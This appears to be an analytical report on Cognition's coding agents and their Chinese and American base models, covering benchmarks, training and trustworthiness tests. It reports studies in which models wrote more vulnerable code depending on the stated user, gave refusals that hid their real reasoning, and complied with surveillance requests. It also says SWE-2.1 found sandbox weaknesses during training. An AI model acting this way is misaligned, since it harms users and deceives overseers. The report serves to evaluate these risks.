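Even with locally hosted weights, an agent with command-line access could send files to an outside address. This risk exists whichever country the model came from, so the sandbox's network limits still matter.

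### Propaganda in Chinese and in English

In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model. CAISI asked the model questions in four languages and measured the percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese-language figure was about as high as DeepSeek R1-0528's, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

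A coding agent rarely discusses politics, but its code can still reflect a political position. An agent building an address form for an online shop, for example, has to decide how to list Taiwan. CAISI's result suggests that this is a small problem for customers who prompt the agent in English and a larger one for those who prompt it in Chinese. But CAISI tested answers to questions, not code, and it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out eight months before K3.

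### Less secure code for some users

In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) interpreted this as a side effect of imposing an ideology on a model. CrowdStrike warned in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that similar biases could affect any model.

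The most direct evidence on a Kimi model comes from Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by an American technology contractor. It compared four Chinese models, including Kimi K2.5, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers kept each coding task the same and changed only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the task. In one version, they told the model it was generating code "for a United States federal agency". Other versions named a Chinese government agency, a Taiwan independence group or a local restaurant.

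Each of the 27 trigger conditions, including one with no stated user, had an English and a Chinese version. The eight tasks ranged from writing a login system to finding ten planted flaws in an existing program. One task was to let administrators download user records as a file, much like the shop's order export. The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times because a trigger shifts the average quality of the code without making every answer worse.

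Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US agency than when no user was stated, with increases of 130%, 20% and 5%. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, had a roughly constant number of flaws for a given amount of code, and Claude showed no increase either. The extra flaws were ordinary-looking mistakes that standard security scanners often missed. None of the models inserted backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program.

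The 130% increase is large, but the study has several weaknesses:

- The researchers ran 3,389 tests and scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, which they put down to refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 conditions, that is between seven and eight scored results for each combination. An increase of 5% could easily be luck.
- The headline comparison is between a US agency and no stated user. A model might write different code for any government, so a comparison with the Chinese agency would be better evidence of political bias.
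- The findings cover English prompts only.
- Booz Allen does much of its work for American defence and security agencies, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

Booz Allen also tested selective refusal with 20 prompts. Eighteen of them form nine pairs, each with a task about China and its Russian equivalent. In one pair, the tasks are to build a tool that detects Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and one that detects Cozy Bear, a Russian group. The pairs help distinguish refusals specific to China from general caution about security work. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", but its chart shows refusal rates on China-related tasks ranging from 2% to 80%, so the pattern can only be a tendency.

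Kimi K2.5 shared this tendency, although its code did not get worse. When a prompt mentioned the Falun Gong religious movement, for example, its reasoning cited China's ban on the group, but the answer shown to the user read like a polite ethical refusal. Another model, MiniMax M2.5, wrote a missile-telemetry program even though its reasoning quoted a rule against military work, and the program referred to six software packages that did not exist. A tester who read only the final answers would have missed the reason in both cases.

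A later study concerns Qwen3-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. When asked for secure code, it was still 27% more likely to produce a hackable application for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. Luria's company, Hirundo, publishes an altered version of the model, so it benefits from the finding. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication by 1 November and no response from the Qwen team.

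Together, these studies make it likely that some Chinese models write worse code for some users. The only result for a Kimi model is reassuring, but it comes from one comparison on K2.5, which is older than the base models of SWE-1.7 and SWE-2.

### Cognition's tests of Kimi K2.7 and SWE-1.7

On 9 July, the day after releasing SWE-1.7, Cognition (2026) wrote that concerns about Chinese base models "are real". Kimi K2.7 had completed 87% of the tasks that other models refuse because of human rights concerns. Cognition said that training on trustworthiness had brought SWE-1.7 to the same level as American models in the company's evaluations.

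Another post the same day described a request to build something for surveillance. K2.7 complied in all eight runs, while SWE-1.7 refused in all eight and cited civil rights and privacy problems. Cognition (2026) argued that a coding agent's trustworthiness has to be tested in the harness where it writes code. That is sensible, because a model that refuses a request in a chat window may comply when the same request arrives as a ticket in a repository of ordinary code.

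Cognition later explained that the evaluation tests whether a model repeats propaganda, whether it complies with problematic requests, and whether its code becomes less secure depending on whom it works for. The July posts include figures only for problematic requests, not for code security, which would matter most to a bank or government agency that uses Devin.

The 87% figure is hard to interpret. If Cognition chose the tasks because other models had refused them, those models would score close to zero by design, and almost any other model would look worse. The post does not say how many tasks there were. The figure also measures general permissiveness more than loyalty to Beijing, since a model with few limits would build a surveillance tool for any government.

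A higher refusal rate is not always better. A model could pass the surveillance test by refusing everything that involves a camera, including software that counts visitors to a shop. A good evaluation would pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one, just as Booz Allen paired Chinese and Russian tasks.

### What eight runs establish

The eight runs are good evidence that SWE-1.7 and K2.7 behave differently in this scenario. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 results into two groups of eight, and only two of them put all the refusals in one group. If the models were equally likely to refuse, a split this complete would occur about one time in 6,400.

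The runs are much weaker evidence that SWE-1.7 always refuses. If it complied with a fraction *p* of such requests, the chance of eight refusals in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁸:

| True rate of compliance | Chance of eight refusals in eight runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 31% | 5% |

At 95% confidence, eight refusals rule out only compliance rates above about 31%. Cognition would need about 300 refusals in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

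More runs of the same scenario would not show how the model handles a different one. Suppose the model refused 300 times to build a system that identifies members of a minority from street cameras. A customer might call the same system "visitor analytics", or divide the work into ten tickets that each look harmless. The 300 runs would not show whether the model would refuse in either case.

### Whether training removes a tendency or only its tested forms

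If Cognition trained SWE-1.7 on scenarios similar to those in its evaluation, the model may have learned a general principle or only to recognise that kind of scenario. Either would produce the same eight refusals. Testing the model on types of request, languages and kinds of user that were kept out of its training would distinguish the two.

Cognition's experience with SWE-check, its bug-finding model, is a reason to expect only partial success. After training, SWE-check matched Claude Opus 4.6 on familiar kinds of bugs but stayed well behind it on unfamiliar ones. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill, but training could carry over to new cases just as unevenly.

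Code security may be harder to correct than refusals. A refusal is easy to see, so a training program can reward it, but a security flaw can go unnoticed in a solution that passes every test. When fixing the midnight bug, a model might correct the dates in the order export and also let any logged-in customer download everyone's orders. A verifier that checks only the dates would give that rollout full reward. And if the training tasks never specify who the code is for, RL has no chance to penalize the model for writing worse code for a particular customer.

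Hirundo's work on Qwen3-Coder tests more directly whether changing the weights can help. The company altered the model to remove its alignment with the party's views. According to Luria, the three gaps Hirundo had measured were gone afterwards, and the model built working applications as often as before on ten other tasks. This is encouraging because those ten tasks would have revealed a general loss of skill. The evidence would be stronger if the altered model had also done well with customers and political subjects that Hirundo had not examined beforehand.

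Cognition concluded that the risks "aren't inherent to open models" and that careful post-training can largely mitigate them. The surveillance scenario supports a modest version of this claim, since the model went from always complying to consistently refusing, but it does not show how far the improvement extends beyond that case. Anyone who can train an open model to refuse can also remove those refusals with further training.

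### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Cognition drew that conclusion as it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched on 27 July, the day Moonshot AI published K3's weights. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says the group builds and shares open tools for protecting software and AI agents. The statement asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and argues that broad restrictions would leave defenders dependent on a few closed providers. It also acknowledges that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards.

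The launch followed an industry letter in support of open weights, which Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the first signatories included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, and Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend.

Cognition contributed its trustworthiness evaluation to the alliance. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published on 4 August, listed the evaluation among the members' tools and repeated Cognition's conclusion that post-training can mitigate the risks. This was a partner's endorsement and added no new evidence. Both companies have a stake in the debate, since Cognition builds products on open models and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them.

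### No known results for SWE-2

No results from the same tests are known for SWE-2. SWE-1.7's results may not apply to it, because Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, not from SWE-1.7. Cognition says SWE-2 builds on SWE-1.7's training recipe, which may have included the work on trustworthiness. The instruction-following overlays could also help when a customer explicitly forbids something. They may not help in the surveillance scenario, where the model needs to refuse a request, because they teach it to obey its user.

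Government tests of K3 itself concentrated on hacking. NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM 5.2. In 41 attempts, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of result. The most capable models succeeded in about 20. These tests measure what K3 can do when someone asks for an attack, not whether it treats users differently.

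Anzen Research tried to fill part of this gap with an audit of K3's honesty, refusals and resistance to manipulation. Anzen's main warning was that the provider's filter, access to the model's reasoning and the wording of a scenario could each change an estimate several-fold. This supports Cognition's argument for testing in the real harness, and it means that a K3 result from a chat service would be a poor guide to how SWE-2 behaves in Devin.

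A customer could run a basic check without access to the weights by giving SWE-2 the same tasks many times and changing only who the code is said to be for. Security testers would then examine the code without knowing who had been named. Several hundred runs would be enough to detect an effect as large as the 130% in Booz Allen's study, but not one of 5%.

### Dependence on Moonshot AI

Cognition can run SWE-2 without a continuing service from Beijing, because Moonshot AI cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded. K3's licence does, however, require a separate agreement for some large businesses. Cognition depends more on Moonshot AI's future models. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, Kimi K3 scored 14.1 points higher than K2.7, and Cognition's training of K3 added another 5.8. If Moonshot AI stopped publishing weights, Cognition would lose its largest source of improvement so far.

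The supplier also decides what a new base model can do. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to release open weights that advanced hacking ability. A company that wants a model for defensive security work would have to do more of that training itself. In the same month, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The proposal was still open for comment, but Chinese law could also affect what foreign companies receive.

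Cognition had no equally strong Western model to build on. When it published FrontierCode 2.0 in October, Cognition wrote that open models had significant room for improvement, "even more so for western OSS models".

### SWE-2 Flash, on an American base

On 4 November, Cognition released SWE-2 Flash, which it called "fully American". Its base model, Inkling-Small, comes from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as SWE-2, and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Cognition offered Flash at a fifth of SWE-2's price and at 200 tokens per second, about three times SWE-2's speed.

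Inkling-Small was a weak coding agent, so Cognition added **mid-training** before RL, similar to Cursor's continued pre-training of Kimi K2.5. Cognition used a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, blogs, code and other sources.

To choose the mixture, Cognition kept some high-quality code out of training. It then trained the model on different mixtures and counted the tokens each needed to reach the same prediction error on that code. For example, if the standard mixture needed 10 billion tokens and another needed 8 billion, the second would be 25% more efficient. The full training had three stages, with the scarcest and best data in the later ones.

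Large-scale RL followed. Cognition changed its method only slightly from SWE-2's and attributes most of the improvement at this stage to better and more varied tasks. The table compares the result with its base model, with SWE-2 and with GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese model of similar size:

| Benchmark | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | SWE-2 | GLM 5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 21.5 | 45.5 | 50.0 | 31.8 |
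| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 23.8 | 14.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 63.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.7 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 84.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9 | 20.0 | 27.3 | 41.8 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 27.4 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| ExploitBench | 11.3 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 36.0 |

Cognition's training contributed far more to Flash than it had to SWE-2. It added 24 points to Inkling-Small's score on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, bringing Flash within 4.5 points of a model ten times its size. On DeepSWE, Flash trailed that model by 12.9 points. Flash easily beat GLM 5.3 Flash on Cognition's own benchmark but scored less than half as high as it did on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A customer who insists on an American base therefore gives up some performance, and how much depends on the work.

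Cognition also said that Flash outperformed all American open-weight models. It did on most of the published tests, but Muse Spark Open beat it on SWE-Atlas QA, 54.0 to 50.0, and the two were almost level on DeepSWE.

The American base removes the dependence on Moonshot AI and the most obvious source of party propaganda. Testing is still needed to determine whether Flash writes equally secure code for every customer, and Cognition's announcement includes no trustworthiness scores.

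Cognition wanted companies, governments and researchers to be able to inspect Flash, train it further and run it on their own machines. But it had also trained the model to help cybersecurity defenders, tripling its ExploitBench score, and attackers could use the same skills. It therefore withheld the weights and announced a programme to share them securely with trusted industry partners and research laboratories, promising details "in a few weeks". For the time being, Flash, the American model for sensitive work, was available only through Cognition, although anyone could download Kimi K3, the Chinese base of SWE-2.

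A day later, Thinking Machines Lab announced its next model and took a similar but shorter route. It kept the weights closed at first and planned to publish them the following week, after outside safety tests. Publishing them would give Cognition a larger American base for a future model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Flash's base. For SWE-2.1, released on 24 November, Cognition started from Kimi K3 again.

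## October and November 2026: a harder benchmark and SWE-2.1

SWE-2 nearly tied with Fable 5.1 on a benchmark that Cognition replaced less than seven weeks later. On 27 October the company published FrontierCode 2.0, on which SWE-2 scored 23.9%, down from 50.0% on the previous version. SWE-2.1 followed on 24 November and scored 41.3% on the new version.

### Larger tasks and unstated requirements

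Cognition kept its grading method but made the tasks bigger and stricter. The tasks come from about 56 repositories instead of 36, a 55% increase, and cover more kinds of work, such as security patches and performance improvements. Compared with FrontierCode 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria.

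The new version puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. A thoroughness criterion is a requirement that the request doesn't state but that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code, such as fixing every instance of a bug. In the online shop, the ticket mentions wrong dates in the order export, but a refund export might contain its own copy of the faulty date code. An agent that fixed only the order export would do what the ticket asked and still fail.

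This is in tension with the restraint that FrontierCode also rewards. In the earlier example, Solution A scored zero because it changed how the shop dated its invoices, which the maintainer wanted left alone. The agent now has to see that the refund export needs the same fix and that the invoices don't. It can't learn this from passing tests, so it has to understand what each piece of code is for.

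Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The task is very hard, but the prompt makes the requirements clear. It lists the features the agent can ignore, describes the hidden tests and asks for a version at least 5,000 times faster.

Unstated requirements can make a benchmark unfair. OpenAI had faulted SWE-bench Verified for tests that demanded a function name nobody could have guessed. Requiring a fix for a second copy of a bug is fairer, because a careful programmer would find the copy by searching the code. Some of the other criteria may be harder to infer, but outsiders can't check because the tasks are private.

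Cognition also audited the tasks more strictly. In 80% of them, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found edge cases that the original programmers had missed. In one project, an auditing agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. The differences may make cheating less useful, because an agent that copies the project's fix from the internet could still fail a blocking criterion.

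### The scores on both versions

Cognition published old and new scores for eight models, each at its best effort level. The last column divides the new score by the old one:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
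| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. It trailed GPT-6 Astra by 18.9 points, up from 3.3. The table does not include Fable 5.1, so it does not directly repeat the headline comparison from September.

Extra blocking criteria lower scores even if each one is no harder than before. Suppose a model meets each criterion with the same probability, independently of the others. If the number of criteria rises by 43%, a pass rate of *p* becomes *p*^1.43. If we treat the scores as pass rates, this gives about 42% for Opus 5.5, 37% for SWE-2 and 31% for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than that, but SWE-2 and K3 each scored more than 13 points lower, so the number of criteria can't explain the new spread. Something about the new tasks, perhaps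 their size or the unstated requirements, is much harder for some models than for others.

### Compressed scores or a fitted model

One explanation for SWE-2's fall is that FrontierCode 1.1 rarely tested the skills that separate the best models from the rest, so scores bunched together and a harder test spread them out. The other is that Cognition's training had fitted SWE-2 to FrontierCode 1.1, so its score of 50.0% overstated its ability. In that case, SWE-2 should have fallen further than other models that had similar scores on FrontierCode 1.1.

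The table shows the compression in the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder kept 55% and 52% of their scores, not much more than SWE-2's 48%, although neither company was involved in FrontierCode or had access to Cognition's training tasks. Kimi K3, without any of Cognition's training, kept only 40%. An outside test had also shown a wide gap in September, when SWE-2 scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.

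But SWE-2 also fell behind models it had led, which a wider spread of scores does not explain. On the old version it led Grok 4.7 by 2.4 points, Gemini 4 Argon by 2.5 and Muse Wonder by 3.0. On the new one it trailed all three, including Grok 4.7 by 4.7 points. Luck could explain some of this, since the standard error of the difference between two models on FrontierCode 1.1 was about 2.1 points. Bad luck on the new version is less likely, because Cognition's November posts gave SWE-2 almost the same score again, 23.8% in one and 24.1% in the other.

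A straight line gives a sharper test. Fitted to the other seven models, it has this equation:

new score = 29.2 + 2.6 × (old score − 48.3)

Each extra point on the old version goes with 2.6 points on the new one, and all seven models lie within 1.6 points of the line. The line predicts a new score of about 33.6% for a model with SWE-2's old score, but SWE-2 scored almost ten points less. The line therefore accounts for about 16 of the 26 points SWE-2 lost, and about ten are specific to SWE-2. Based on the same line, a model with SWE-2's new score would be expected to score about 46.3% on the old version, 3.7 points below SWE-2's published result.

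Seven models are a small sample, and the close fit is partly luck. Cognition later published both scores for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, which scored 42.4% on the old version and 21.9% on the new one. That puts it eight points above the line, nearly as far from it as SWE-2 is on the other side, so a model can fall this far from the line without having trained for either version. The 3.7-point excess is also only about two and a half standard errors of a single FrontierCode 1.1 score, and it is less impressive because it is the largest of eight.

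Comparing SWE-2 with K3, its base model, leads to a similar conclusion. SWE-2 led K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so some of the gain from Cognition's training clearly carried over. But scores are more spread out on the new version, so the lead should have grown to about 15 points if the whole gain had carried over. By this estimate, roughly two fifths of the gain carried over.

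The most likely explanation is that compression caused most of the fall and a mild fit to FrontierCode 1.1 caused some of it. The fit could have arisen without leaked tasks, because Pan and colleagues had written that Cognition was refining the same principles of good software engineering in both FrontierCode and its training. A habit of making small, careful changes helps less when the reference solutions are nearly twice as long and the agent has to look beyond the request.

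The new version also weakened SWE-2's claim to be good value. In October, Cognition described a Pareto frontier with Opus 5.5 at the expensive end and GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's Sol models at the cheap end, but did not mention SWE-2. Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 27.7%, almost four points more than SWE-2. Its place at the cheap end suggests that it also cost less per rollout. If so, a buyer who cared only about cost and score would have had no reason to pick SWE-2 at its best effort level for this kind of work.

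### SWE-2.1: a second run from the same weights

For SWE-2.1, Cognition went back to Kimi K3 and again used only RL. Cognition published these results:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 65.8 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
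| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 38.8 | 68.8 | 73.1 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 61.3 | 77.4 |

These scores are best compared with each other, not with earlier ones. Cognition had reported 56.3 for SWE-2 on SWE-Atlas QA three weeks before, so the test or the setup must have changed. Moonshot AI had reported 77.8 for K3 on ProgramBench in July, which can't be on the same scale as the 31.5 for the newer K3.1.

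The improvement in the table is far too large to be due to chance. SWE-2.1 gained 17 points on FrontierCode 2.0, which narrowed the gap with Opus 5.5 from 23 points to 6, and it gained between 22 and 27 points on three outside tests. It remained further behind Opus 5.5 on other tests, with about three quarters of its score on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE Marathon and about two thirds on ProgramBench.

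The result also bears on the "post-training ceiling". SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 have the same number of parameters and started from the same weights. Cognition's first post-training run raised K3's score on FrontierCode 2.0 by about six points, and the second by more than 23. The modest gains in September therefore reflected Cognition's tasks and methods at the time more than any limit in K3.

### Tasks that last for hours

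Cognition attributes much of the coding gain to its work on general intelligence and long tasks. It added training tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours, in areas including science, performance engineering and cybersecurity.

Long tasks can teach an agent skills that short ones can't. A wrong decision in a five-minute task soon causes a test to fail, but in a six-hour task the agent may build on a bad design for two hours before problems appear. It then has to work out which decision to undo. It must also write summaries good enough to continue from when its context fills up. The larger changes in FrontierCode 2.0 probably require the same skills.

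Learning from long tasks takes a lot of rollout time, however. Eight attempts at a six-hour task take 48 hours of rollout time and produce eight rewards. In the same time, the system could run 576 attempts at a five-minute task. Long tasks also make training less stable. Before SWE-2.1, the average rollout length often oscillated during Cognition's training runs.

Delay is one way such swings can arise. Because asynchronous RL learns from rollouts that are a few steps old, any correction responds to how long the rollouts used to be. Suppose the best length is 100 minutes and the average is 140. At each step, training closes half of the gap that it sees. These invented figures show the average length with up-to-date information and with information that is two steps old:

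| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 140 | 120 | 110 | 105 | 103 | 101 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-step delay | 140 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 110 | 123 |

The delay makes the rollout length swing above and below the target instead of settling. The length keeps falling after it passes the target because the training program is still reacting to long rollouts from earlier steps, and it later overshoots in the other direction for the same reason. During the short phase, the model learns to stop early and may fail long tasks it could previously finish. During the long phase, a few enormous rollouts supply most of the tokens in each update.

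Mixed task lengths could make this worse. Attempts at five-minute tasks come back quickly, while attempts at six-hour tasks arrive much later, from an older version of the model. The training program receives mostly short attempts for a while, then a batch of long ones.

Cognition changed its algorithms to control rollout length, though it describes the change only in outline. Once rollout length fluctuated less, it could train for many days, and scores on held-out tasks rose steadily. The extra training time and the new, long tasks were introduced together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. They probably depended on each other, since the long tasks would have been little use in a run that kept breaking down.

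### More time and faster text

Cognition used ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, to test how working longer affects a model's results. In ExploitGym, an agent tries to break into a target and capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Cognition plotted the share of flags captured against rollout length, from three minutes to six hours. To compare models fairly, it calculated the time as if every model generated text at the same speed, then added the actual time commands took to run.

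Each doubling of the time added about the same number of points to the share, so going from 15 to 30 minutes helped about as much as going from three hours to six. The model kept finding new solutions for hours, but each extra hour brought fewer than the last. Each doubling added more points for SWE-2.1 than for its base model.

Cognition released SWE-2.1 Ultrafast, which runs the same model on Cerebras hardware and generates text ten times faster. An agent also spends time waiting for builds and tests, which Ultrafast doesn't speed up. If a three-hour job consists of two hours of generating text and one hour of running commands, Ultrafast would finish it in 72 minutes, 2.5 times as fast.

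*Cognition's SWE-2.1 Doubles Its Coding Benchmarks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that customers can use SWE-2.1 only inside Devin and cannot download its weights. Subscribers to the Pro, Max and Teams plans got two weeks of free use. Faisal calls the fast version Lightning. He also notes that no one had independently evaluated the model at the time.

### Kimi K3.1: the same base, trained by its maker

Meanwhile, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model in Cognition's table, on 23 October and released the weights by 4 November. The download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3. On its Kimi blog, the company describes the model as a version of K3 with further post-training, using much more compute and RL across hundreds of domains at once.

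Two companies thus started from the same model, trained it further with RL and published results within about a month of each other. K3's Terminal-Bench score below is for version 4.0, and the other two are for 4.1:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 | SWE-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 41.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 or 4.1 | 21.5 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

Moonshot AI's training nearly tripled K3's score on Terminal-Bench, a gain of almost 40 points, but raised its score on FrontierCode 2.0 by no more than two points. The two benchmarks must therefore test fairly separate skills. Cognition's training more than doubled both scores.

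The pattern fits what each company is building. Moonshot AI sells a general model, and its announcement covers 3D modelling, financial research and games as well as ordinary coding. In one internal test, K3.1 Pro spent 167 assignments improving a simulated human body until it could walk for 11.2 seconds without falling. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports particularly large gains in work that requires repeated coding, debugging and revision. A program can check most of this work by running the result, as Terminal-Bench does. Cognition sells an agent that changes other people's code, and the maintainers of that code can reject a change even if it runs perfectly.

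Cognition's own benchmark could still favour Cognition's model. Dividing each model's FrontierCode 2.0 score by its Terminal-Bench 4.1 score gives an idea of how much:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 ÷ Terminal-Bench 4.1 |
|---|---|
| SWE-2.1 | 0.83 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.71 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 0.71 |
| Muse Wonder | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.33 |

SWE-2.1's ratio is a little above those of the four models from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With a ratio of 0.72, it would have scored 36% on FrontierCode 2.0, about five points less than it did. That gap is a rough estimate of any home advantage, though it could also reflect a real speciality in this kind of work. Kimi K3.1 is much further from the group. Four companies with no part in FrontierCode have models that do well on it, so K3.1's low score looks like a real weakness rather than a quirk of Cognition's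 grading.

The choice of harness may have lowered K3.1's score. Cognition's chart of FrontierCode 2.0 costs lists six harnesses, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code is not one of them, so K3.1 probably ran in another company's. But K3 scored almost the same in two harnesses on DeepSWE, and a poorly matched harness would be unlikely to lower a score by 20 points. K3.1 also trailed SWE-2.1 by 12.5 points on ProgramBench and 16.1 on SWE Marathon, neither of which Cognition designed.

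Customers could learn little about this difference from general rankings. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 on its overall index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53. On FrontierCode 2.0, however, GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high as K3.1. Moonshot AI charged $2 per million tokens of new input and $10 per million of output, a third less than SWE-2's list price. Companies had good reason to choose the cheaper Kimi model for jobs that a program could check, but were better off with SWE-2.1 when they wanted changes their maintainers would accept.

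Cognition might have got better results by starting from K3.1, but it probably didn't have time. Moonshot AI released those weights about three weeks before SWE-2.1 came out, and the training run alone took many days.

### Greater hacking ability and a restricted version

SWE-2.1 improved even more at attacking software than at writing it. Cognition reported these scores:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
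|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 36.1 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 91 |
| ExploitGym, intended attacks | 12.1 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 34.5 |
| ExploitGym, all captured flags | 18.1 | 44.8 | 29.3 | — |
| CWE-Bench v2 Public | 54.0 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 67.3 |

The two ExploitGym rows differ because an agent can sometimes reach a flag without using the flaw the task is about. SWE-2.1 captured 44.8% of the flags but only 27.3% through the intended attack, so about two fifths of its captures came by another route. The lower figure better measures whether the model can exploit a given flaw, though the higher one may matter more to a company whose systems are under attack.

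Some of the increase came from Cognition's cybersecurity tasks, but general training seems to raise hacking ability too. Moonshot AI tried to limit this ability in K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls the company's account of this unusually frank for a product launch. K3.1 still scored 74.7% on ExploitBench in Cognition's table, while NIST had measured 32% for K3 in an earlier test. The two set-ups may have differed, but so large a rise suggests that a model can learn much of this skill from ordinary programming and long practice with tools.

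During training, SWE-2.1 found four new weaknesses in Cognition's sandbox, and automatic monitoring alerted the researchers each time.

The two companies handled the risk differently because they distribute their models differently. Once Moonshot AI publishes weights, it can't supervise their use, so any limit has to be in the model itself. Cognition keeps SWE-2.1 on servers it controls, so it could leave the ability in place and add safeguards that detect and block a narrow set of highly harmful activities. The safeguards allow most legitimate work, including most defensive security work.

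Some defensive work still triggers those safeguards. For example, a security team may need a working attack on its own system to show that a flaw is dangerous. Cognition therefore made SWE-2.1 Cyber, a version with looser safeguards, for its Devin Security product. SWE-2.1 Cyber runs the product's normal scans, while deep scans can use Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. Customers using other parts of Devin get the standard version.
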